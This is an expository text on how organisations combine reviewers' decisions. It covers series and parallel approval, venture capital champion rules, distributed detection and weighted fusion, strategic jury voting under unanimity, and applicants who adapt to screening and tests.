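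Csaszar gives two reasons to doubt that cautious funds simply chose cautious rules. First, a fund loses as much by missing a dollar of gains as by suffering a dollar of losses, so it has no reason to prefer one error. Second, structure made no difference to mistakes in selling, whereas a hidden trait such as caution ought to affect sales as well as purchases. The second argument is weaker because managers told him that selling was semi-automatic, often triggered by preset prices or tax considerations, so a manager's caution might not have affected sales either.

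### Venture capital and the single champion

Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, often use different approval rules for different investments. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest such firms in the United States and received answers from 35. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% let one partner go ahead unless somebody vetoed the deal. At the next stage, only 20% let a single partner go ahead. Fewer still did so for investments in mature start-ups, where most firms required a majority or unanimity.

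A firm's general boldness or caution can't explain why it changes its rule between stages. Firms told Malenko, Nanda and colleagues that they used champions to catch outliers (*Catching outliers*, the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2024). More than half of the start-ups that receive venture capital fail completely, while a few earn enormous returns. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, z1 is so much larger than z2 that β is small even if good start-ups are rare, and a small β favours a low threshold.

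Another reason rests on the assumption that each partner understands a different aspect of a start-up, such as its team, product or market. When returns are extremely uneven, an outstanding start-up is more likely to have one exceptional strength than to be very good at everything, so most partners will see little to like. The investor Marc Andreessen complained that adding up partners' scores gives a firm "the mush in the middle".

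For example, suppose that one of five partners can see a start-up's exceptional strength and approves it with probability 0.9, while each of the others approves it with probability 0.2. The start-up has a 96% chance of approval if one partner is enough, 17% if three must approve and about 0.1% if all five must. Letting a single champion approve a start-up protects against missing a hidden strength, just as a veto protects against approving a bad item whose single flaw only one specialist can find. But champions need high standards, because if all five partners had only a 0.2 chance of approving a start-up, at least one would still approve it 67% of the time.

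In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, Malenko and colleagues calculate that a fund has a 55.7% chance of at least one tenfold return with a champion rule, 20.2% with a majority rule and 15% with unanimity. These figures come from their model, not from the firms' results. The advantage disappears if partners care too much about their own pet projects. The survey therefore shows what successful firms do and gives a plausible reason for it, but it doesn't show that the rule made them successful.

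The venture capital firm NextView describes a similar practice. Some of its best investments had a lead partner with high conviction and several colleagues who were merely willing to support the decision. The firm requires unanimity for follow-on investments in the same companies, since by then it has bought most of its stake and there should be fewer unknowns. The k-of-n formula counts only yes and no votes, so it leaves out a colleague who says "I support you" or a partner who chooses not to use a veto. Such responses may be what makes champion rules workable.

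Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, come closer to testing the results. They obtained the records of a large American accelerator, a programme that invests in start-ups and trains their founders. The accelerator chose the start-ups with the highest average scores from its judges. Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which it would have chosen if it had ranked each start-up by its highest score from any single judge, then compared the start-ups on which the two methods disagreed. The accelerator had accepted 48 of these because of their average score and turned down 63 that one judge had rated highly.

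The consensus choices were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business, but their later valuations were about 32% lower. This would be expected if champions find more failures and more big successes. But the accelerator invested only in the consensus choices, so its money and training may explain why more of them survived. The valuation result is statistically weak and covers only 79 start-ups. The valuations came from later funding rounds, so the comparison left out start-ups that never raised money again, which could make a rule that produced more failures look better than it was. The judges had also discussed each start-up before scoring it, so their scores were not independent. An accelerator would have to fund some start-ups chosen by each method to separate the effect of the rule from that of the money.

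## Combining the decisions of unequal reviewers

Counting votes treats every reviewer as equally good, but a hospital may ask both a senior radiologist and a trainee to read a scan, and a bank may check a loan with both an experienced officer and a computer model. Engineers study such cases in the theory of distributed detection. Sensors, such as radars, each send a short message about what they observe to a fusion centre, which makes the final decision by applying a fusion rule to the messages. According to *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, a survey of the field by Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), the original motivation was military surveillance, and researchers have since used the theory to study organisations too.

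In the simplest version, each sensor sends a 1 if it detects a signal and a 0 if it does not. If a 1 stands for approval, the sensor's detection rate is p1 and its false-alarm rate is p2. Under the AND rule, the centre acts only if every sensor sends a 1, as in series review. Under the OR rule, it acts if at least one sensor sends a 1, as in parallel review.

Engineers use "serial" and "parallel" differently from Sah and Stiglitz. They call a network parallel if every sensor reports directly to the centre, whatever fusion rule the centre uses, so a committee that requires unanimity has a parallel network but a series rule. In a serial network, or tandem, each sensor combines the previous sensor's decision with its own observation, then passes its decision to the next. A chain of vetoes is a tandem in which nobody can reverse a rejection. In an ordinary tandem, each sensor can reverse either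 an approval or a rejection.

### Weighing the votes

Once the centre has everyone's votes on an item, it should calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those votes if the item is good divided by their probability if it is bad. Approving the item does less expected harm than rejecting it if this ratio is above β, which is the cost ratio multiplied by the share of bad items and divided by the share of good ones. Comparing the likelihood ratio with β is called a likelihood-ratio test.

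If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, each vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the rule in Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*. Each approval adds ln(p1/p2) to a total, each rejection adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p2)), which is negative, and the item goes ahead if

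total > ln(cost ratio × bad share/good share).

Every reviewer has a separate p1 and p2, so every reviewer has separate weights:

| Reviewer | p1 | p2 | Weight of an approval | Weight of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.9 | 0.2 | +1.50 | −2.08 |
| Stricter | 0.8 | 0.1 | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| Weaker | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.56 | −0.69 |

The usual reviewer is lenient, so a rejection from that reviewer carries more weight than an approval. The stricter reviewer has equally good evidence but requires more of it to approve an item, so the two weights swap and an approval counts for more. A reviewer who approved good and bad items equally often would have weights of zero.

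With 900 good items and 100 bad ones, the cut-off is ln(cost ratio/9). This cut-off is −0.59 at a cost ratio of 5, zero at 9 and 0.80 at 20. When one usual reviewer approves and another rejects, the total is 1.50 − 2.08, or about −0.58, so the item should go ahead at a cost ratio of 5 but not at 20. This agrees with the earlier threshold of about 5.1. If all the reviewers have the same error rates, the total depends only on the number of approvals, and the rule becomes k of n.

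The weights also show why unanimity is usually a poor rule for large committees. If six of seven usual reviewers approve an item and one rejects it, the total is 6 × 1.50 − 2.08, or about 6.9. The single rejection should then stop the item only if the cost ratio is above about 9,300.

Researchers have discovered weighted voting more than once. *Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* notes that Chow showed a weighted majority is the best way to combine independent pattern recognisers. It also connects the problem to Condorcet's eighteenth-century model of juries, in which every vote counts equally.

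### When to ignore a weaker reviewer

Suppose two usual reviewers are joined by the weaker one, who approves 70% of good items and 40% of bad ones. An item with a given set of votes should go ahead if the cost ratio is below the figure in this table:

| Usual reviewers | Weaker reviewer approves | Weaker reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 319 | 91 |
| Split | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| Both reject | 0.25 | 0.07 |

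The weaker reviewer's vote matters only when the cost ratio lies between the two figures in a row of the table. At a cost ratio of 5, that vote should break ties, since even a poor opinion is valuable when the better ones cancel out and the decision is close. Total harm is then equivalent to 142 false rejections, compared with 191 when the two usual reviewers work in series and 189 when they work in parallel.

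At a cost ratio of 20, the weaker reviewer's vote should not count. Their approval is too weak as evidence to justify going ahead when the two usual reviewers split, and their rejection is too weak to stop an item that both have approved. With the two usual reviewers in series, the harm is 251 units. Giving the weaker reviewer an equal vote and requiring two approvals raises it to 394, and giving them a veto raises it to 422. An organisation that adds a junior member to a panel for training should therefore be careful about giving that member a vote.

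To set the weights, an organisation needs each reviewer's error rates, which it seldom knows. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* proposes estimating them by treating the centre's decisions as correct. A sensor that often disagrees with the centre then loses weight. This could work well when most of the sensors are good, but it could also lower the weight of the one reviewer who notices what everyone else has missed. Estimating the rates by thoroughly checking a sample of items is safer but costs more.

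### The ROC curve

So far each reviewer has had a fixed standard. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows what the same reviewer could do with other standards. It plots p1, the share of good items approved, on the vertical axis against p2, the share of bad items approved, on the horizontal axis. Relaxing the standard moves the reviewer along the curve from the bottom left corner, where they reject everything, to the top right corner, where they approve everything.

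The curve for a reviewer who guesses is a straight diagonal line. A competent reviewer's curve rises steeply at first, because the items with the strongest evidence are nearly all good, and flattens as the reviewer starts to approve items with weaker evidence. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of an item that barely passes. Better evidence moves the whole curve towards the top left corner, where a perfect reviewer would be.

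If the evidence again follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad items, the usual reviewer's ROC curve passes through that reviewer's own rates, p2 = 0.2 and p1 = 0.9, and the stricter reviewer's rates, 0.1 and 0.8. Two usual reviewers have combined rates of 0.04 and 0.81 in series and 0.36 and 0.99 in parallel, so neither arrangement is better on both rates.

A fairer comparison resets the reviewers' standards until every arrangement approves the same share of bad items. The share of good items that each approves is then:

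| Bad items approved | One reviewer | Two in series | Two in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 65% | 81% | 78% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| 36% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

Adding a second reviewer makes a large difference, at least when few bad items may pass. The choice between series and parallel review has a small effect. Series is slightly better when the organisation wants few bad items to pass, and parallel when it can tolerate more.

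A second reviewer can't produce this improvement unless the reviewers change their standards. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that two equal sensors with fixed error rates cannot detect more signals than one sensor at the same false-alarm rate. To approve exactly 20% of bad items, two usual reviewers would have to toss a coin to choose between the series and parallel rules, and they would then approve 90% of good items, the same as one reviewer. Three equal sensors can do better than one if each detects more than half of the signals and raises false alarms less than half of the time.

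### When a designer resets the standards

Now let a designer choose the standard that minimises total harm for each rule. For two reviewers with the usual quality of evidence, the totals are:

| Cost ratio | Series, usual standard | Parallel, usual standard | Series, best standard | Parallel, best standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 81 | 80 | 71 |
| 9 | 207 | 333 | 177 | 177 |
| 20 | 251 | 729 | 249 | 265 |
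| 100 | 571 | 3,609 | 423 | 497 |

The gap between series and parallel review shrinks by more than nine-tenths at every cost ratio in the table, and at a ratio of 20 it falls from 478 to 16. Parallel review had looked worse mostly because the standard was too lenient for that arrangement.

A reviewer's best standard depends on the rule because the rule determines when that reviewer's decision changes the outcome. In series, it does so only if the other reviewer approves, which is itself evidence that the item is good. At a cost ratio of 20, β is 2.2 and the other reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by about 4.1. A reviewer should therefore approve any item whose own evidence has a likelihood ratio above 2.2/4.1, or about 0.54. In parallel, a reviewer's decision changes the outcome only if the other reviewer rejects. That rejection divides the odds by about 2.4, so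 the reviewer should approve only items with a likelihood ratio above about 5.4.

Under these standards, each reviewer in series approves 91% of good items and 22% of bad ones, while each reviewer in parallel approves only 60% of good items and 3% of bad ones, which would look absurdly strict to someone who did not know the rule. Yet the two organisations make similar numbers of mistakes, with about 151 false rejections and 5 false approvals in series, and 141 and 6 in parallel.

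Even after the designer has reset the standards, series review has a small advantage when β is above 1, here a cost ratio above 9, and parallel review has one when β is below 1. They tie at 1 because the two bell curves are mirror images. Under the usual standard, the dividing line was a cost ratio of about 5.1, so at a ratio of 7 the better rule depends on whether anyone can change the standards. Other kinds of evidence can break the tie. In *Decentralized Detection With Correlated Gaussian Observations* (Yagnik, 2019), the two sensors' readings were correlated when a signal was present but independent when it was not. With signals present half the time, the AND rule did at least as well as the OR rule.

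The number of reviews can matter more than this small gap. At a cost ratio of 20, with the reviewers taking turns, the best series arrangement takes about 1,840 reviews and the best parallel one about 1,450. If each review costs a tenth as much as a false rejection, parallel review has the lower total cost, at 410 compared with 433 for series review.

The reviewers' standard also has to change when the rule does. If the organisation switches from series to parallel but its reviewers keep the standard that was best for series, harm at a cost ratio of 20 rises from 249 to 793. Switching the other way without changing the standard raises it from 265 to 574. A manager who abolishes a second signature to speed things up may therefore do great damage, almost all of which could be avoided by adjusting the standard at the same time.

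### What the theorems require

Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, began the theory of how to choose such standards. They showed that if the sensors' observations are independent given whether a signal is present, each sensor should use a likelihood-ratio test, so only its cut-off has to be chosen, however complicated its observations are. They considered two sensors and no fusion centre, but Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, notes that their proof contained everything essential for extending the result to more sensors and a centre. The result also holds for tandems and for any tree of sensors in which messages flow towards one final decision-maker.

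The theorem does not give the best cut-offs. Each sensor's best cut-off depends on all the others, as in the example with two reviewers. A designer can adjust one sensor at a time until no single change helps, but a better solution may require changing several at once. Tsitsiklis reports that this method still works quite well in practice.

Identical sensors should not always use identical cut-offs. Tsitsiklis gives an example from Tenney and Sandell in which two wrong decisions do far more than twice the harm of one. If that penalty is large enough, the two sensors should use different cut-offs so that they seldom make the same decision, since they can't both be wrong when they disagree. He calls this penalty somewhat artificial, but mentions a less artificial example in which the goal is to minimise the centre's chance of error.

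Identical cut-offs are harmless in two cases. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* that two sensors lose nothing by using the same cut-off if their noise is independent and follows identical bell curves. The second case is a large number of independent, equally good sensors distinguishing between only two possibilities, such as good and bad. Tsitsiklis showed that, under mild technical conditions, a common rule then makes errors fall at the best possible exponential rate as the number of sensors grows. Computational experience suggests that a common cut-off already works very well with about ten sensors.

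When all reviewers use the same cut-off, the best fusion rule is to approve if at least k of the n reviewers approve, so an organisation has to choose only the cut-off and k. Viswanathan and Varshney cite a result that neither series nor parallel review is optimal for a large number of sensors, even when the designer can set the cut-offs.

Finding the exact optimum for unequal reviewers is much harder. Viswanathan and Varshney point out that there are 168 rules for combining the decisions of four reviewers and 7,581 for five, even if the centre considers only rules under which an extra approval never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The designer would have to find the best cut-offs for each of these rules.

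Tsitsiklis describes a proof that, when observations are dependent, choosing what the sensors should report is NP-complete even for two sensors that each send a yes or a no. This means that no method can solve every large case quickly unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. For fixed sensors, *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the weighted sum to correlated decisions.

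### Passing decisions down a line

A tandem of two is always at least as good as two sensors that report to a centre with no information of its own. The second sensor can do whatever the centre would have done, and can also use the strength of its own evidence. At a cost ratio of 20, the best tandem of two reviewers causes about 219 units of harm, compared with 249 for the best series arrangement.

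The second reviewer in this tandem applies two standards. Among items that the first reviewer approved, the second approves about 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Among those the first rejected, the second approves about 47% of the good ones and 1.4% of the bad ones. The second reviewer is like a manager who usually accepts an analyst's advice but overrules it when the evidence is strong enough.

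When two reviewers are not equally good, the best order can depend on how common signals are. Tsitsiklis mentions a counterexample that shows this, which followed a conjecture that the better reviewer should always go last. In a numerical study, Yagnik found that putting the better sensor last worked slightly better for a class of cases in which simple cut-offs are optimal. It also made the result less sensitive to the first sensor's cut-off.

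Long tandems perform badly. Suppose a line of usual reviewers handles the 1,000 items at a cost ratio of 9, so that the cut-off for the total is zero. Each reviewer forms a private yes or no, combines it with the message from the previous reviewer and passes on whichever decision looks better. The second reviewer passes on an approval only if both have privately approved, since a split gives a total of about −0.58. The third reviewer then receives either an approval worth 3.01 or a rejection worth −1.62. The third reviewer's private approval (+1.50) or rejection (−2.08) is too weak to reverse either message.

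The third reviewer therefore repeats the message, and so does everyone after that. A line of a hundred reviewers would make the same 171 false rejections and 4 false approvals as two in series. If all hundred instead sent their private votes to a centre, it would make almost no mistakes. The line does worse because each reviewer passes on only a single yes or no, which has to combine their own evidence with that of everyone before them.

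Better rules can delay this problem but not always remove it. *Distributed detection by a large team of sensors in tandem* (Papastavrou and Athans, 1992) shows that the error of a tandem with yes/no messages approaches zero as the tandem grows if and only if the log-likelihood ratio of each sensor's observation is unbounded, so that a sensor can occasionally receive evidence strong enough to overturn any earlier decision. Evidence that follows bell curves meets this condition, but a private yes or no with fixed error rates does not. Tsitsiklis notes that even when the error approaches zero, it generally does so much more slowly than in a network where everyone reports to a centre.

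According to Viswanathan and Varshney, it is not known in general how many sensors are needed before a centre outperforms a tandem. They also point out that one broken link greatly reduces a tandem's performance.

Most large organisations form a tree rather than a line, with several people reporting to each manager. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008) proves that errors still fall exponentially as a tree grows, provided that the number of levels stays limited. If each manager has only two subordinates, a growing tree needs more levels. *Error Probability Bounds for Binary Relay Trees with Crummy Sensors* (2011) finds that the exponent in such trees grows only with the square root of the number of sensors, even if some sensors fail. Quadrupling the number of sensors therefore doubles the exponent, but would quadruple it if they all reported directly to one centre. If managers can pass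 on only a yes or a no, this is an argument for fewer levels and more subordinates per manager.

### What a yes or no leaves out

The centre can learn from a yes or a no which side of a cut-off the evidence fell on, but not how far from it. If reviewers sent the strength of their evidence as a score, the centre could add the log-likelihood ratios directly.

For two reviewers at a cost ratio of 20, sending scores would cut total harm from 249 in the best series arrangement to 175. This reduction of 74 units is far larger than the 16-unit difference between the best series and parallel arrangements. An organisation deciding whether to require one signature or two might therefore reduce harm more by asking the signatories how sure they are.

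Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated how much accuracy is lost when a centre receives yes/no votes from four sensors instead of their raw data. Each sensor detects 95% of signals and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the sensors' noise is independent and follows a bell curve. If the centre requires at least two yes votes, it detects 99.95% of signals with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. With the raw data, it could detect 99.98% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In review terms, a panel that combined yes/no votes would approve 14 of every thousand bad items, compared with 1 if it combined the reviewers' full evidence.

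Reviewers can recover most of the loss by sending only part of what they know. Thomopoulos and colleagues let each sensor add one or more bits to indicate the confidence of its decision, and found results comparable to those from raw data. Tsitsiklis reports that four or five possible messages are sometimes nearly as good as unlimited information.

A four-point scale works well in the running example. Suppose two reviewers each grade every item from 1 to 4, and an item is approved if its grades add up to at least 6. Two 3s are enough, as are a 4 and a 2, but a 4 and a 1 are not. With well-chosen boundaries between grades, a good item gets a 4 from each reviewer 61% of the time and a 1 only 2% of the time, while a bad item gets a 4 only 3% of the time and a 1 about 54% of the time. Total harm at a cost ratio of 20 is then about 189, so the two extra grades recover about four-fifths of what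 is lost by limiting reviewers to yes or no.

Engineers still study even the smallest versions of these problems. Sardellitti, Takahara and Alajaji (2025), in *Optimal Binary Signaling for a Two Sensor Gaussian MAC Network*, work out how two sensors with different noise levels should send yes/no messages over a shared noisy channel. Unlike sensors, human reviewers may use the same scale differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. The centre has to learn how each person uses the scale, and a reviewer who cares about the outcome can exaggerate.

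## How reviewers and applicants adjust to the structure

To minimize total harm, a designer would set different standards for reviewers in series and in parallel. In practice, reviewers often set their own standards, knowing who else will look at an item. Sah and Stiglitz examined this case in the second half of their 1986 article. Error rates can also change for other reasons, such as reviewers putting in less effort when they expect a colleague to check. But a change of standard alone is enough to overturn some of the results that assume fixed error rates.

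### Choosing a standard

In this version of the model, a reviewer observes a project's true profit, x, plus a random error, and approves the project if the total is above a reservation level, R. The chance of approval is p(x, R) = 1 − L(R − x), where L is the distribution function of the error.

In a hierarchy, the two bureaus choose R to maximise the whole organisation's expected profit, E[x × p²]. In a polyarchy, each of the two firms maximises its own expected profit. Firm i reviews half of the projects first, plus the projects firm j rejects from the other half, so its expected profit per project is ½E[x × pᵢ(2 − pⱼ)].

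Sah and Stiglitz show that the firms choose a higher R than the bureaus if both bureaus use the same level and no level is at its extreme. The lower bureau knows that somebody will check its approvals, and the higher bureau knows that somebody has already checked the projects it receives. A firm has neither assurance, and some of the projects it sees have already been rejected elsewhere, though it cannot tell which. Sah and Stiglitz see this caution in firms that require an expected return above 20% although their projects earn much less on average.

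In the running example, with bell-curve evidence and a cost ratio of 20, two firms that each maximise their own profit would approve about 69% of good items and 5% of bad ones. Their standard is much stricter than the best standard for series review, and total harm in parallel review is 289, compared with 729 under the usual standard.

A designer would set an even stricter standard for parallel review, which would reduce the harm to 265. When a firm rejects a doubtful project, the other firm gives it a second opinion, but the first firm earns nothing if the project turns out well. Each firm therefore approves some projects that the firms would jointly do better to leave to a second opinion.

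A firm that rejects a project also adds to the other firm's work, because the other firm then has to review it. With the usual reviewers, each firm receives 500 new projects, of which 50 are bad, and 85 of the other firm's rejects, of which 40 are bad. The rejects raise the share of bad projects in its pile from 10% to 15%. If firms labelled their rejects, the next firm could apply a stricter standard to those alone, but labelling costs money and mainly helps a competitor. Spending on better evidence also affects the other firm, which would have taken up some of the good projects that a more careful firm finds. Firms therefore overestimate what careful screening is worth to the economy.

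### When most items are bad

With fixed error rates, a worse pool favours series review. Sah and Stiglitz give an example in which a worse pool favours parallel review once reviewers choose their standards. In their example, a good project earns as much as a bad one loses, and the random error is equally likely to take any value between −u and +u. The difference between p1 and p2 is then the same at every useful standard.

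For the usual reviewers that difference is 0.7. At the highest useful standard, such a reviewer approves 70% of good items and no bad ones. At the lowest, the reviewer approves all the good items and 30% of the bad ones. Either kind of error can thus be avoided completely. For 1,000 items with a cost ratio of 1, the numbers of mistakes are:

| Good items | Series, usual standard | Parallel, usual standard | Series, own standard | Parallel, own standard |
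|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 85 | 255 | 63 | 27 |
| 700 | 145 | 115 | 27 | 153 |

When only 300 of the 1,000 items are good, the firms in parallel choose the highest standard. They approve nothing bad, and a good item fails only if both firms reject it, which happens to 27. The bureaus in series choose the lowest standard and let through 63 of the 700 bad items. When 700 items are good, everyone chooses the lowest standard, and series review is better because a bad item has to pass twice. In this example, parallel review earns more if fewer than half of the items are good. Sah and Stiglitz thought most ideas were unprofitable, so they took the example as a point in favour of polyarchies.

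The 153 mistakes in the last column are more than the firms would make if they kept the usual standard. They could cut the number to 63 by agreeing on the highest standard, but neither firm would want to keep to the agreement.

The reversal depends on the uniform error. With 300 good items and equal stakes, β is about 2.3, so series review keeps its slight advantage if the evidence follows bell curves and a designer sets the standards. An organisation with a poor pool therefore can't tell which structure is better until it knows how its reviewers' evidence is distributed and how the reviewers will respond.

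### Voting as if one vote decides

Reviewers can also adjust by voting against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied this in juries that must be unanimous to convict. If conviction counts as approval, the jurors are reviewers in series, convicting an innocent person is a false approval, and acquitting a guilty one is a false rejection. Unanimity should make false approvals very rare.

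Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, that each juror privately receives a clue that is right 70% of the time, and that jurors consider the two mistakes equally bad. On a jury of twelve, a juror whose clue points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote to convict, so the juror should assume that they do. If the others vote according to their clues, all eleven clues point to guilt, which makes the odds of guilt about 11,000 to 1. The juror's own clue lowers the odds only to about 4,800 to 1, so a juror who wants the right verdict should vote to convict.

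If everyone reasoned like this and always voted to convict, however, the other votes would carry no information and each juror should follow their own clue again. The stable outcome lies in between. Jurors with a guilty clue vote to convict, and jurors with an innocent clue vote to convict with some probability s. With n jurors whose clues are right with probability c, s has to satisfy

[(c + (1 − c)s)/((1 − c) + cs)]ⁿ⁻¹ = c/(1 − c).

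The fraction in square brackets is how much more likely a juror is to vote to convict a guilty defendant than an innocent one. The equation says that n − 1 such votes must exactly balance one clue of innocence, so that a juror with that clue is willing to vote either way. With three jurors s is 0.31, with six it is 0.65 and with twelve it is 0.82. The mistakes are then:

| Jurors | Innocent convicted, unanimity with honest votes | Innocent convicted, unanimity with strategic votes | Innocent convicted, majority | Guilty acquitted, unanimity with strategic votes | Guilty acquitted, majority |
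|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% | 22% | 50% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 19% | 7% | 48% | 26% |
| 12 | Almost none | 21% | 4% | 48% | 12% |

The majority is two of three jurors, four of six or seven of twelve. Jurors have no reason to vote against their clues under these rules, because a vote changes the outcome only when the others are about evenly divided.

With six or twelve jurors, a unanimity rule convicts more innocent people and acquits more guilty ones than majority rule does. Under unanimity, adding jurors makes wrongful convictions more likely. As juries grow very large, unanimity would still convict about 23% of innocent defendants and acquit about 47% of guilty ones, while the errors of majority rule would disappear.

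The result is weaker if jurors are more afraid of convicting the innocent. Suppose they consider it nine times as bad as acquitting the guilty. Twelve jurors then convict about 0.5% of innocent defendants if they must be unanimous, and about 0.9% if eight votes are enough. Unanimity does protect the innocent here, but jurors acquit 86% of the guilty under it, compared with 28% under the eight-vote rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer accordingly say only that unanimity may lead to a high probability of both errors.

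### When honest voting is safe

Ten years earlier, Sah and Stiglitz had found a condition that seems to rule this problem out. If each reviewer approves at least half of the good items and at most half of the bad ones, and at least one of these rates is not exactly half, then honest voting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other reviewers do. The usual reviewers easily meet the condition, and so do the jurors above.

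The two results are compatible because Sah and Stiglitz compared honest voting only with its reverse, in which a reviewer approves whatever looks bad and rejects whatever looks good. They set aside rules that ignore the evidence, such as approving everything. They reasoned that an organisation that wanted a member to approve everything would do better to shrink the committee and change its rule. A juror can't shrink the jury, but always voting to convict has much the same effect as leaving it.

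This agrees with the earlier thresholds for adding a veto, where a third reviewer in series reduces harm only if the cost ratio is above 22.8. At a cost ratio of 5, a third reviewer who understands this and shares the organisation's aims will sign whatever the other two have approved. This looks like negligence from outside, but it is the best the reviewer can do under the rule. Without the third signature, the organisation would get the same decisions for less work.

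### Talking first

Real jurors talk before they vote, and if they cannot agree, the result is usually a mistrial, not an acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) added each of these features to the model and found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, meaning that no juror gains by being the only one to depart from it. When jurors vote honestly, unanimity leads to fewer mistakes than any other rule.

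Mistrials help because a juror's vote can then change the outcome in two situations. If everyone else votes to convict, which suggests that the defendant is guilty, the juror can turn a conviction into a mistrial. If everyone else votes to acquit, which suggests that the defendant is innocent, the juror can turn a mistrial into an acquittal. The juror therefore no longer has a one-sided reason to ignore their own clue. Discussion helps more directly, because jurors who want the same thing can tell each other their clues, and then they will all favour the same verdict under any voting rule.

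Discussion works less well if jurors disagree about how much doubt is reasonable, because someone who fears a wrongful conviction may keep quiet about evidence of guilt. It also takes time, and a group that needs only a majority may stop talking once it has one. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

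*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Subjects in groups of three or six each received a private clue that was right 70% of the time, then voted under a rule where "conviction" required either a majority or a unanimous vote. Some groups could deliberate first. Under unanimity without deliberation, 36% of subjects with an innocent clue voted to convict in groups of three, and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. Subjects did vote against their own evidence, and more often in larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

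The verdicts fitted the theory less well. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's claim. One reason is that unanimity multiplies small differences in behaviour. If 48% of jurors with a clue pointing to innocence vote to convict, and everyone with a clue pointing to guilt does, then six jurors convict about 7% of innocent defendants instead of the predicted 19%, which is about the same as under majority rule. An occasional careless vote to acquit lowers the figure further, because one such vote prevents a conviction. The experimenters could explain both the votes and the verdicts with a model in which people sometimes err, but make serious errors less often.

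The experiment should somewhat reassure organisations that worry about false approvals and require many signatures. It also confirms that when reviewers know others must sign too, their signatures carry less information than their independent opinions would.

### What applicants submit

Applicants also respond to the structure. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if inventors are less likely to win approval in a hierarchy, the hierarchy has to offer a larger reward for each accepted project to get the same effort. In the running example, a good item has an 81% chance of approval in series and a 99% chance in parallel, so the reward in series would have to be about 22% larger.

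The effect on bad items can be much stronger. Suppose that applicants know whether their items are good, and that applying costs a tenth of what approval is worth to them. A bad item is worth submitting to one reviewer, who would approve it 20% of the time, or to two in parallel, who would approve it 36% of the time, but not to two in series, who would approve it only 4% of the time. Adding a second veto to a single reviewer therefore keeps all 100 bad items from being submitted, whereas with a fixed pool it would prevent only 16 approvals. This effect is hard to maintain, because reviewers who see only good items have reason to relax, and once they do, bad items become worth submitting again.

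A heavier application burden can drive away applicants with good items instead. If the burden equals 85% of the value of approval, as it might for a grant that takes months to write, even these applicants will avoid two reviewers in series, though they would still apply to one reviewer or to two in parallel. A harsh procedure therefore improves the pool only when the burden deters applicants with bad items but not those with good ones. Applicants who don't know how good their items are can't sort themselves this way.

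### Preparing for known tests

Applicants can also change how an item looks. In Europe, banks report their leverage ratio (capital compared with total assets) every quarter and their liquidity ratio (liquid assets compared with expected cash outflows) every month. Some banks reduce their liquid assets just before the quarter ends, which improves the leverage ratio, and replenish them afterwards. This legal practice, called "window dressing", motivated *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026), which studies the order in which an agency should give two tests when an applicant must pass both.

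In their model, applicants know their own attributes and can fake different ones before each test, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. Passing is worth as much to an applicant as it costs to fake a change of one unit. The agency wants to pass as many qualified applicants as possible but may never pass an unqualified one, which amounts to an infinite cost ratio.

With a single test, the agency can set the pass mark one unit above the true standard. Unqualified applicants would have to fake more than one unit, which isn't worth it, while qualified applicants would have to fake at most one, so passing is still worthwhile for them. With two tests, raising both pass marks this way excludes some qualified people. If the tests measure unrelated things, someone who only just meets both true standards has to fake a unit on each. Even the easiest way to do this takes effort equal to about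 1.41 units, which is more than passing is worth.

The order matters when a change that helps on one test hurts on the other, as it does for the banks. If applicants know the order, they can prepare for the first test and then change again for the second. If the order is random and they never learn which test came first, they may have to satisfy both tests at once. For any given pair of tests, a known order therefore lets more applicants through, including more unqualified ones.

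Qiu and Shan prove that the best procedure in this model uses a fixed, known order and makes the tests stricter than the true standards. The proof is simple for the case in which the agency picks the order at random and reveals the first test only after giving it. If the agency kept the same tests but announced the order beforehand, at least as many qualified applicants would pass and everyone unqualified would still be excluded. The result would be an average over two fixed orders, so one of them must do at least as well. The case in which applicants never learn the order is harder, because the agency may also have to replace one of the tests. An earlier version, *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), extends the result to tests that reveal an applicant's current attributes exactly.

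Repeating the tests doesn't help either. A third test doesn't add work for applicants who satisfy both requirements at once, but it makes passing harder for those who prepare for one test at a time, some of whom are qualified. It is better to offer two procedures and let applicants choose one in advance. Qiu and Shan construct a pair of procedures that together pass every qualified applicant and nobody else, and they suggest that chatbots could make such personal arrangements easy to provide.

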